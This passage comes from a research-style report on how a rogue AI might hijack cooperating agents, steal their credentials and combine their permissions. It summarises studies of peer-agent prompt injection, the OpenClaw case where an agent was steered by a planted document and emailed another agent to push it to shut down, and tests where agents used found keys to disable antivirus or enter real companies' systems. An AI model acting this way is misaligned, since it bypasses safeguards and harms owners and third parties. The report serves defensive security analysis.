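| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

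Across all models, the peer route worked for 81% of the combinations of model and version, compared with 74% for the user route. The gap was much larger for the models that resisted the user route best, such as the two Claude models and Llama 4. But for five of the 18 models, including DeepSeek-R1, the peer route worked for fewer versions than the user route.

Five models identified a user's request as malicious but still ran the malware. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that models treat having a tool as permission to use it.

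### Two weeks with live agents

Both of those experiments used short, scripted tasks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed agents for longer and with less scripting. In February 2026 they set up OpenClaw agents with email accounts, memory files, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

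Shapira and colleagues reported eleven case studies of failures and several failed attacks. They didn't try to estimate failure rates, since a single example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They also didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels.

One case resembles how a rogue AI might control a host remotely. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and could use it to send Ash new orders. Few of the earlier promptware attacks achieved this through the model itself.

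Ash refused the planted orders about half the time. The researcher then reworded them, sometimes in response to Ash's reasons for refusing, until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the chat server and sent Flux manipulative emails meant to make it shut down. It also shared the link to the constitution with other agents without being asked. The removals succeeded, but Shapira and colleagues describe the shutdowns only as attempts.

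In another case, after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it about an invented emergency that included accusations against a named person. Ash emailed the warning to its whole mailing list and to others. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post.

Agents could also use up each other's resources. A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves. The researcher had to instruct each agent separately, so this doesn't show one agent hijacking the other.

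Some attacks aimed at several agents failed completely. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing hidden instructions for any agent that read it to send out its identifier and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the instructions and refused. It refused again when they came in an image.

Doug and Mira likewise rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim poorly. They asked the owner's chat account to confirm its user's identity, although the email had said this account was stolen, and each agent treated the other's agreement as further evidence. They reached the right conclusion, but a hijacked Mira could have reassured Doug in much the same way.

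### Instructions from installed skills

A skill is a file of instructions, not an agent, but researchers can use skills to compare the same text arriving through different channels. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open source agent frameworks, eight of which had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub. They first traced 1,566 routes through the frameworks' code by which text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file.

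Their software then wrote a test skill for each route and kept revising the skills that didn't get through. Each skill carried a unique marker. Wang and her co-authors first checked whether the marker appeared in the inputs to the sensitive operation, which would show that the skill's author controlled the call. They checked separately for a harmful effect. They verified 104 flaws, but only 33 could still be exploited when the agents received the same text as a direct prompt.

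These are counts of flaws found after repeated attempts, so they don't give the odds that any one malicious skill would succeed. Wang and colleagues also ran 633 real skills from public collections, and 743 of 2,963 tests (25.1%) used one of the vulnerable routes without attacking anything. After making small malicious edits, they obtained 15 complete attacks.

### Do agents trust other agents too much?

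Lupinacci and colleagues argue that models treat other agents as trustworthy because safety training deals mainly with requests from people. Triedman and colleagues put more weight on the fact that a request's origin gets lost, so the request looks like another agent's ordinary output.

If models trust other agents simply because they are agents, they should obey a peer agent more often than a user on almost any request. If the disguise matters more, they should do so only when the request looks like normal work.

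The comparison of 18 models can't isolate the effect of the sender, because other things changed too. When the command came from another agent, the agent with the terminal received it without the pushy text that surrounded it when it came from a user or a document. That text may have made some models more cautious. The agent with the terminal also had standing instructions saying that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. A model that refused a user's message but ran another agent's command may have been responding to the wording or to these instructions.

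A follow-up test by Lupinacci and colleagues is evidence against the idea that agents simply trust their peers. They replaced the terminal with a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds, and tried GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack still worked through users and documents, but it failed on all three models when it came through a peer, because the second agent took the address it needed from the message and ignored the rest. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to a lack of persuasive text. When they used a file-search tool that can also start other programs, all three models complied with the peer again.

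Agents in other settings also resisted peers and false authority. The agent Ash refused to delete its entire memory file even after another agent argued that this would not harm its identity. In a four-agent pipeline that Safin and colleagues tested, a forged approval in a document did not persuade the reviewing agent.

The skills study fits better with the idea that an agent's role matters. In one OpenClaw example, the user asked the agent to use a skill and follow its instructions, and the framework also told the agent to read and follow the matching skill file, so the agent had good reason to treat the file as part of its job. But the agent's role can't explain every flaw that disappeared when the text came as a prompt, because skill text can also reach a sensitive operation through the framework's own installation code, which doesn't depend on a model following the text.

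A cleaner test would change only the sender and keep the wording and standing instructions the same, but none of these experiments did that. For now, the evidence best supports the limited claim that agents tend to carry out requests that look like part of their job. This is still bad news for owners, since a rogue AI could word its requests that way. It also suggests that malware may be unusually easy to refuse. By contrast, when a sales agent asks an accounts agent to pay an invoice, the request may look entirely normal, with nothing wrong except who will get the money.

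### What the rates leave out

Researchers chose the permissions of the agents in these trials, which ran on computers with little or nothing of value. Lupinacci and colleagues gave their agent full use of a terminal in the main test, and its standing instructions mentioned security only in passing. Some agents in Ash's group had administrator rights, and none had limits on their tools. A firm might grant its agents much less, or might give them access to payments and customer records, which these experiments didn't include. We can't infer from a successful malware installation on a test machine how much an intruder could do in either case.

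The attackers also knew how the systems were laid out, because they had built them or studied them beforehand. In Triedman and colleagues' trials, some of the planted text addressed the code-running agent by its role. Lupinacci and colleagues arranged their poisoned document so that a search was more likely to return the malicious part. An intruder in an unfamiliar firm would not have this knowledge at first.

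Most of the measured attacks needed only one or two handovers. Longer tasks seem to be harder, at least on the older models. With GPT-4o in every role in CrewAI, a malicious web page got the system to the point of running the remote-control program in 62% of runs. Success fell to 27% when the system had to collect personal information and send it out. The extra steps took place within one team, so these results don't show how the success rate changes when control has to pass through agents belonging to several owners.

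Another gap is in testing threats that build up across sessions. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that did this. The separate memory tests in *AutoRedClaw* address part of the gap, but a rogue AI would need planted text to both survive and take effect in the same agent.

The two experiments that measured how often attacks between agents succeeded used no model version later than July 2025, and the rates could be higher or lower with newer models. Newer models may be better at spotting a suspicious request, but they may also be better at finishing a long task after being misled. In CrewAI, attacks that involved stealing data usually succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with the weaker GPT-4o mini, probably because GPT-4o handled several steps more reliably.

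The scripted trials also had no defenders watching the agents and able to intervene. *Agents of Chaos* suggests what owners might do. One researcher spent over an hour pressing Ash to leave the chat server, and Ash agreed. Ash's owner then told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately reversed its decision. In the invented emergency, people began asking about Ash's warning within minutes, but Ash had already sent the emails.

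## What credentials can a hijacked agent take and use elsewhere?

In the experiments on hijacked agents, an intruder needed a model's cooperation at each step, and models sometimes refused. An intruder who copies an agent's key no longer needs that cooperation. A rogue AI, for example, can use the key to log in to the service directly, even after the owner switches off the agent.

Agents hold many credentials because they can't do much without them. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, says these include database logins, cloud keys, model keys and tokens for online services. Developers often keep them in plain text on the machines where the agents run.

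### Borrowed and stolen access

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent connects to the payment system with a key from a settings file. A rogue AI that hijacks the agent could use this borrowed authority by having the agent schedule a payment, or it could have the agent send out the key. If the payment system accepts the key from anyone who presents it, the key is a bearer credential, and the rogue AI can schedule payments from another computer.

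An attacker who uses a hijacked agent's access without taking its credentials must work through the host, but can reach everything the host can, including the firm's internal network and accounts whose passwords the agent never sees. In its advice on running OpenClaw safely, Microsoft (2026) warns that the agent inherits the trust given to its machine and to the identities it can use. A stolen key works only with the services that accept it, but the attacker can usually use it from anywhere.

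Cleaning the host stops an intruder from acting through the agent, but a stolen key keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. An owner who deletes the planted text and restarts the agent may think the incident is over while the intruder is still using the key.

An intruder who acts through the host also leaves different traces from one who uses a stolen key. In the first case, the agent's logs may show the planted text and what the agent did next, but the payment system records only its usual caller at its usual address. In the second, the agent's logs show at most the theft. The payment system records each later use and might flag an unfamiliar address, but not reliably. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cites a warning in Microsoft's documentation that someone with an application's secret can blend in with its normal activity.

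An attacker who misuses an agent's access can quickly go on to steal its credentials. The Pillar researchers who misled Google's agents ended by copying a bot's token. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world*, from June 2026, describes how an Anthropic coding agent could expose its model key when it processed text from strangers on GitHub. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that, in an attack on METR, an AI research organisation, the attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent, prompted the agent to reveal its model key and used the key for about three weeks.

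### What an agent may hold

How useful a copied credential is depends on its type. The table gives typical values, but services and owners can set many of them differently.

| Credential | What it usually opens | How long it usually works | Does a copy work away from the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | One service, often with all the rights of the account | Often until someone cancels it | Usually, unless the service accepts only certain addresses |
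| Delegated-access token | The parts of an account that the user approved | About an hour for many access tokens; weeks or longer for the refresh tokens that renew them | Usually, though renewal may also require the application's own secret |
| Browser session | Whatever the user can do on that site | Hours to weeks | Often, unless the site ties the session to one device |
| Service identity | Whatever the firm has granted to a program | Hours for an issued token; months or years for a stored secret | Usually for tokens and secrets, but only the machine can request new tokens |
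| Signing key | Anything that trusts the signature | Until the owner replaces it | Yes, unless special hardware holds the key |

An API key can give an intruder access beyond the service it was made for. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google in which an intruder entered a company's cloud environment with an exposed GitHub personal access token, which works much like an API key. The intruder then switched on AI services there and tried to get more graphics hardware for running models. According to Biometric Update, NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that fixed API keys and long-lived tokens don't prove who is presenting them.

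Delegated access lets an application use someone's account without knowing the password. The user approves the application once, and it receives an access token and often a refresh token. An intruder who has both can keep obtaining new access tokens after the first one expires. Changing the password may not shut the intruder out, because the tokens work without it.

When someone logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a session token to present with each later request. The user has already passed any two-factor check by then, so a thief who copies the token often doesn't face one. An agent working inside the user's browser doesn't need a copy. The browser may already be logged in to email, internal tools and cloud accounts, as a commentary in SC Media points out. The commentary describes BragJack, a demonstration by the researcher Gal Weizman in which a malicious browser extension took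 over the AI assistants in Chrome, Edge and several other browsers. Google and Microsoft have fixed the problem.

Service identities are accounts for programs. Some programs log in with a stored secret that a thief can copy. Cloud providers let the machine request short-lived tokens instead, so developers have no secret to store, but an intruder on the machine can request tokens too. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code copied stored secrets and also requested new tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that the services issued any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told the outlet that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential".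 An intruder who loses access to the machine can't request more tokens, but those already issued may keep working, and replacing the stored secrets doesn't cancel them.

A stolen signing key can be more dangerous than any single stolen login. Many websites sign the login tokens they issue so that they can recognise them later, and someone with the signing key could produce a valid token for any user, including an administrator. Some organisations keep such keys in hardware that makes signatures but never releases the key, so an intruder can sign tokens only while they have access to that hardware.

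### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The best-documented theft of an agent product's credentials happened in August 2025. Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, offered an AI chat agent called Drift. Customers used delegated-access tokens to connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of an intruder who used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many firms' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder then searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judge that harvesting credentials was the intruder's main purpose.

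Their account doesn't give the number of victims. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* gives a similar scale. The figure of 700 is not a count of confirmed thefts.

At first Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised, because the intruder had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The intruder could not reach other accounts at the same companies, because those accounts had never been connected to Drift.

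Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift tokens on 20 August. The intruder could no longer use them to get into Salesforce, but any passwords and keys the intruder had found in the exported data still worked until each victim replaced them.

The intruder stole the tokens behind the chat agent, and none of these accounts describes anyone misleading the agent itself. One supplier's product had tokens for hundreds of firms, so a rogue AI that wanted access to many companies might gain more by attacking the supplier of a popular agent than by hijacking its customers' agents one at a time.

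### Leaked keys and faster searches

Many credentials are already public, so an intruder can collect them without compromising a host. In its 2026 survey, GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. It retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. These figures come from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, which is written from GitGuardian's point of view, and the company benefits if the problem looks large.

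The 64% applies only to secrets that GitGuardian had already confirmed, not to all 28.65 million, though even a small fraction of that total would be a lot of working keys. In a narrower count, GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP servers, which supply agents with tools, and verified 2,117 of them (about 9%) as valid. The rest may include working keys that it couldn't check.

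Agents have made it faster to find and use credentials. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes a second-quarter case in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud environment and set up a team of AI agents there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that the attacker planned, built and ran a credential-harvesting campaign in under six hours, compromising thousands of credentials belonging to others. The agents fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without manual help. The attack traffic came from the victim's own cloud, so its addresses looked legitimate.

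Google separately found an exposed server that attackers used to sort, test and manage a stockpile of more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Nothing connects this stockpile with the six-hour campaign.

ARTEX, an open source framework for testing the security of systems by attacking them, brought these methods to more people. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Its author published it on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). By the time the author withdrew the source code, people had made more than 12,000 copies. In November the developer platform WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its test environment and breached one of the company's internal sales applications.

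Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, then used those secrets inside the organisations that owned them. In one case, an agent went from searching public code to taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for secrets, in five minutes. When some of its requests failed, the agent changed them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

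Infobae points out that the five-minute figure comes from a single observed case and is not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* adds that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general, without naming ARTEX. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* recounts a slower case from the security company Barracuda, in which one unused cloud key led to about ten compromised cloud accounts over 44 hours. Fast searching also doesn't guarantee many break-ins. The security company CrowdStrike reported that one group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key points, but CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine.

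### Why cancelling a key may not be enough

Owners can stop an attacker from using a stolen credential by revoking it, but only if they know they need to. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes an attacker who planted malware in 73 of Microsoft's repositories in 2026. Researchers believe the attacker used credentials stolen about a month earlier, which Microsoft had apparently never replaced.

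An intruder may also have used the first key to create others. In October 2026 Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group it links to the Chinese state, had compromised application identities connected to ConnectWise, a cloud backup supplier. The group tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* notes that these attempts were not confirmed breaches. In some customers' accounts, though, Microsoft found added credentials and changed permissions. ConnectWise could disable its own connections but could not check what the intruder had left in each customer's account.

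### Agents that used keys nobody had pointed them to

The attackers who used ARTEX wanted credentials and set their agents' goals accordingly. A rogue AI would have to decide for itself that a key was worth taking, and some evidence suggests that current models do this.

GitGuardian's researchers gave an ARTEX agent a simulated code repository containing nine planted credentials. Some prompts told it to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security. In every run where the agent investigated, it began looking within 13 seconds and found eight of the nine credentials. It isn't very surprising that the agent searched for secrets, since this is a natural part of a security assessment. The model declined to use the credentials it found.

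In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, agents used credentials they found while doing routine office work in a simulated company. Irregular tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills. In one test, a user asked for information from a document that only administrators could open. The lead agent sent a second agent to fetch it and, when the second agent reported that it had no access, kept pressing it to find a way. The second agent then found the signing key for the company's wiki in published source code, posed as an administrator and returned the restricted information. In another test, antivirus software blocked an agent from downloading malware on a backup server. The agent found an administrator's password in an unrelated script and used it to switch off the protection and finish the download.

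Nobody had told either agent to bypass security, but the agent in charge had been told not to take no for an answer, and the backup agent had been told not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular gives no rates, and it notes that the backup agent was likely to refuse once the antivirus software had blocked the file. The tests show that an agent under pressure will sometimes use a key it finds, but they don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary firm.

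The simulated company left an administrator's password in a readable script, which Irregular acknowledges is a well-known mistake, and a signing key in published code, which is another. Irregular's claim that the company did everything right by conventional standards is therefore hard to accept.

In May 2026, during a security test run by Irregular, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies without authorisation. According to SC Media, it found working credentials in public code in two cases and guessed a password in the third. Google's confirmation became public in September. Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering at Google, said that Gemini had stopped once it was inside and that all three companies had been informed. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI behaved similarly in the same test. Gemini had a reason to look for a way in because it was taking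 a hacking test, but it didn't need anyone to show it where to find credentials.

### Is this a new kind of attack?

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, argues that agents make possible a third kind of lateral movement, beyond the network connections and stolen logins that intruders have long used. An intruder who misleads an agent can use the agent's authorised connections to several systems without obtaining a credential.

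Schneider argues that persuading an agent to misuse its token is not just credential abuse, because it presents defenders with a different problem from token theft. When an agent uses its own permissions, the logs may contain no failed login or unusual connection. In one demonstration he describes, text in a cloud machine's labels led a security agent to use tools beyond its intended task.

Others think AI mainly speeds up attacks that rely on familiar carelessness. Cybersecurity360 blames the ARTEX attacks on the usual poor handling of secrets and cites Microsoft's finding that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes attackers using it to speed up their existing workflows. The SC Media commentary makes the same point about Gemini, since someone had left working credentials in public and never cancelled them. The arguments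 partly match the commercial interests of those making them. Schneider sells agent security assessments, and GitGuardian, which emphasises leaked credentials, sells tools for finding them.

They disagree partly because they have different incidents in mind.

| Case | Did someone mislead an agent? | Did someone take or use a credential? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's help desk | Possibly | No | Schneider's view |
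| Google's ADK repository | Yes | Yes, in a demonstration | Both |
| METR's model key | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Cline | Not proven | Yes | Both, if an agent was misled |
| Salesloft Drift | No sign of it | Yes | Ordinary credential theft |
| Microsoft's five-minute case | No sign of it | Yes | Ordinary credential theft |
| Gemini test | No sign of it | Yes, by finding two and guessing one | Ordinary credential theft |

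Schneider's main example is Cline, a coding assistant, but it fits his definition less well than he suggests. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that the title of a GitHub issue could mislead the agent that sorted Cline's issues and lead to the theft of Cline's publishing token. Eight days later, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. Schneider thinks the intruder very likely followed Khan's route, though the public advisory doesn't establish this.

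Attackers can also get onto a machine first and then use its agents to look for credentials. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malicious updates to popular software packages that led to the theft of thousands of developers' credentials. Once installed, the malware checked for AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon that it could use to search for secrets.

In Irregular's wiki test, the company's own agent found a published signing key while doing a job for an ordinary user. Publishing the key was a familiar mistake, but no outsider stole it or planted any text. The test therefore doesn't fit neatly with Schneider's account, which assumes an intruder who persuades the agent, or with the usual advice on leaked keys, which assumes a thief from outside.

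Replacing a stolen key after an attack shuts out the thief. But if a stranger's email misled the agent, replacing every key won't fix the problem, because the agent will receive the new keys and another email could mislead it again.

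## What can several agents' permissions do together that none can do alone?

A rogue AI that controls several agents can combine their permissions without stealing any keys. To know what it could do, the owner has to work out what those permissions allow together. Adding a third agent to the earlier supplier example shows how.

### Paying a new supplier

Suppose a firm has three agents. The mail agent can answer routine confirmation messages from the firm's mailbox. The coding agent maintains the firm's internal software and can edit the supplier list. The purchasing agent can pay any supplier on the list, up to $500 an order and 20 orders a day. When someone adds a supplier, the software emails the firm and waits for a reply before the new entry takes effect.

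A rogue AI is trying to get the firm to pay an account that the AI controls. The coding agent can propose the account as a supplier but can't confirm the entry. The mail agent can answer confirmation messages but can't create the entry. The purchasing agent can spend up to $10,000 a day, but only with suppliers the firm already uses. If the AI controls all three agents, it can add the account, confirm it and pay it up to $10,000 a day.

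The purchasing agent could already spend that much, so the combination changes only who receives the money. The three agents don't need to contact each other, because the supplier list and the confirmation email carry the result of each step to the next. The chain would still work if the firm blocked every message between its agents, as long as the rogue AI could instruct each agent.

### Calculating the gain

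The combined reach R(G) is everything a set of grants G allows through chaining. Mathematicians call this a closure, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate it for AI systems. The calculation starts with the grants and a list of rules, each specifying what a step requires and what it makes possible. It adds a rule's result whenever all of that rule's requirements are present, and stops when no rule adds anything new.

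In the example, write c for confirming messages, e for editing the list and p for paying listed suppliers. Write l for getting the stranger's account onto the list and s for paying it. There are two rules:

e and c together allow l

l and p together allow s

No agent satisfies either rule alone, so R({c}) = {c}, R({e}) = {e} and R({p}) = {p}. With all three grants, the first rule adds l, which lets the second add s. The combined reach is therefore {c, e, p, l, s}.

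For n hosts with grants G₁ to Gₙ, the gain from combination is

R(G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ) − (R(G₁) ∪ R(G₂) ∪ … ∪ R(Gₙ)).

The minus sign removes everything that at least one host could already do alone. Here that leaves {l, s}.

| Agents under the rogue AI's control | Can it list the stranger? | Can it pay the stranger? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | No | No | None |
| Mail and purchasing | No | No | None |
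| Coding and purchasing | No | No | None |
| Mail and coding | Yes | No | l |
| All three | Yes | Yes | l and s |

An owner who checked the agents in pairs, looking only for improper payments, would find no problem.

Combining hosts' permissions can produce a gain only if several hosts together can meet a rule's requirements and no single host can. Two hosts with identical grants gain nothing together, because each can already meet every requirement that the other can. Unrelated grants don't produce a gain either. For example, no rule uses both permission to book a tennis court and permission to pay suppliers, so holding both allows only bookings and payments. Complementary grants can produce a large gain because each new result may satisfy another rule, as listing the stranger does here.

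If every rule had only one requirement, the gain would always be zero, because any chain would begin with a single grant and the host with that grant could follow it alone. A diagram that shows only which permission leads to which other permission will therefore not show the payment to the stranger.

### Adding another agent or a person

If the rogue AI hijacks a second mail agent that uses the same mailbox, the agents' combined reach stays the same because the first agent already had access to that mailbox. The second agent might still be useful as a backup if the owner cleans the first.

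Adding a second purchasing agent doesn't change R(G), because the set records what is possible but not how much or how often. Yet if the second agent has its own allowance of 20 orders a day, the rogue AI can now send the stranger $20,000 a day. If the firm applies the limit to its bank account instead of to each agent, the second agent adds no money. Spera's model can't represent an allowance that runs out, because it treats a capability as permanently available once someone has gained it.

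Suppose the software accepts a new supplier only after a member of staff confirms it in person. The rule for l then requires both e and a human confirmation, h, which none of the agents can give. The combined reach shrinks to {c, e, p}, so there is no longer any gain.

This works only if the agents cannot obtain h. The hijacked mail agent could write to the member of staff from the firm's own mailbox and say that the supplier is genuine. If that persuaded them, the gain would return, but the calculation would show it only if the list of rules included one that leads from the mail agent's permissions to h.

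Removing c, e or p would also prevent the payment. Spera uses the term "minimal unsafe set" for a set like {c, e, p}, which allows something forbidden but becomes safe if any one member is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined grants include at least one such set. A firm could therefore list the minimal unsafe sets once and compare each new group of agents with the list.

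Spera's quick method for calculating reach is enough to check whether a set is minimal and unsafe, because one can apply it to the whole set and then again with each member left out. Spera therefore seems to be mistaken in classing this problem as coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method unlikely. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is slow because there may be so many. If an attack has 20 requirements and either of two grants can meet each one, there are 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, more than a million.

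### How common are steps with several requirements?

Spera's main theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, and Spera acknowledges that the underlying idea is old. The paper is more useful for its conclusion that checking each of an agent system's components separately cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a company with a provisional patent on the method, and so has an interest in showing that firms need it.

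A companion paper by Spera, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), applies the idea to a telephone company with separate billing, service and payment agents. Each is safe alone, but the billing and payment agents together reach a forbidden capability. The paper also claims that every pair of agents is safe, which contradicts this example.

To see whether such rules matter in practice, Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools. In 42.6% of the tasks (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench), at least one step needed several capabilities at once. The TaskBench figure relies on the benchmark's own labels, while an automatic rule identified the steps in ToolBench. Two people checked a sample of the ToolBench tasks and mostly agreed with each other, but Spera accepts that the rule may still count too many or too few such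 steps.

These figures suggest that steps with several requirements are common in ordinary work, but they don't measure how often a firm's agents can do something dangerous together. The benchmarks record what a task needed, not which permissions real owners had granted, and a step that needs two capabilities may be harmless, or one agent may carry it out alone.

### Can an owner always work out the answer?

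R(G) is easy to calculate when the agents, grants and rules are fixed. But real systems change as agents start sub-agents, open accounts and alter settings, and each change may make further changes possible.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems that change in this way. They represented a system as a table with a row for each user or program (a "subject") and a column for each thing it might use (an "object"). Each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. A command checks the table for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

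In their terms, a right leaks when a command adds it to a table cell that didn't already contain it. The leak counts even if the system deletes the right immediately, as when one program briefly reads a file through another. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could leak a particular right.

No algorithm can determine, for every protection system, whether a particular right can leak. The proof shows how to build a protection system that imitates any given Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects represents the machine's tape, and their rights represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that predicted every leak could therefore also predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which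 is known to be impossible.

The proof relies on commands that can create new subjects without limit. If a system has no commands for creating things, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it may take impractically long. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later reported an error in the 1976 paper's proof of how hard the question is for these systems.

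Whether an algorithm can decide if a system is safe also depends on how many rights each command checks. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes later results for systems that never delete anything. An algorithm can decide safety if each command checks only one right, but no general algorithm exists if commands may check two. Every rule in the supplier example has two requirements, but R(G) is still easy to calculate because the rules create no new agents or accounts.

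An owner can still check a particular set of agents. Harrison and colleagues stress that their theorem rules out a single method that works for all systems, and that people can prove individual systems safe. But their advice on how to do so is harder to follow with agents. They suggest leaving trusted subjects out of the test, because a file's owner can always give rights away and would otherwise make almost every system look unsafe. The owner of the agents can't leave one out just because it has behaved well so far, since a stranger's email might hijack it later.

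Agents also routinely create new subjects in the form of sub-agents. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) tested a standard installation of OpenClaw and found that it didn't limit sub-agents to the resources their roles required. The same weakness appeared with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the framework was at fault. An owner who calculated a sub-agent's reach from its intended role would underestimate it.

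### When rights can only be taken or granted

The safety question becomes much easier if the system has a few fixed rules. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) uses what is now called the take-grant model, which represents a system as a graph, with points for users, programs and files, and arrows for the rights that one has over another.

The model has four rules. If Alice has a "take" right over Bob, she can take any right Bob has over something else. If she has a "grant" right over him, she can give him any right she has. She can create something new, with any rights over it. She can also remove her own rights.

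Alice can create as many new things as she wants, but an algorithm can still decide whether she could ever obtain a particular right. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

Bishop calls a group of subjects an island if take or grant rights connect them all, directly or through other members. Every member can obtain any right that another member has. As long as everyone cooperates, it doesn't matter which member holds the take or grant right over the other. For example, if Alice can take rights from Bob, Bob can still get one of Alice's rights if she helps him.

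Early work on the model assumed that everyone would cooperate in this way. That assumption is very pessimistic for a company's staff but more realistic for hosts that a rogue AI already controls, although an agent's model may still refuse a particular request.

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) considers what happens when people don't all cooperate. It defines theft as obtaining a right without any of its original owners granting it to anybody. An owner may still contribute in some other way, and Snyder notes that a thief could trick an owner into doing so, which would make the owner a confused deputy.

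Snyder also calculated the fewest subjects who must act for a right to reach a particular person. Each subject can pass rights within a certain part of the graph, and rights can cross between parts where they overlap. This minimum is the number of parts needed to cover the route, plus one for each point in the middle that has to act itself. A point has to act, for instance, if both of its neighbours can take from it but neither can give it anything. For a rogue AI, the equivalent would be the fewest hosts it must control to reach a goal, which is three in the supplier example.

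The take-grant model shows how rights move, but not what someone can achieve by combining them. The coding agent edits the supplier list and the purchasing agent pays, each using its own permission, so neither acquires the other's right. To discover that these permissions together allow the payment, the owner would also need the rules that connect the list, the confirmation and the money.

Information can also move without a transfer of rights. Under one of Bishop's rules, a person writes to a shared file and another reads it. The reader learns what the writer knows without gaining access to the writer's sources. Two agents that share a project file can pass information the same way.

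### Apps that combined their permissions

Android let researchers study combined permissions in widely used software. Each app has its own permissions, but apps can also send each other messages.

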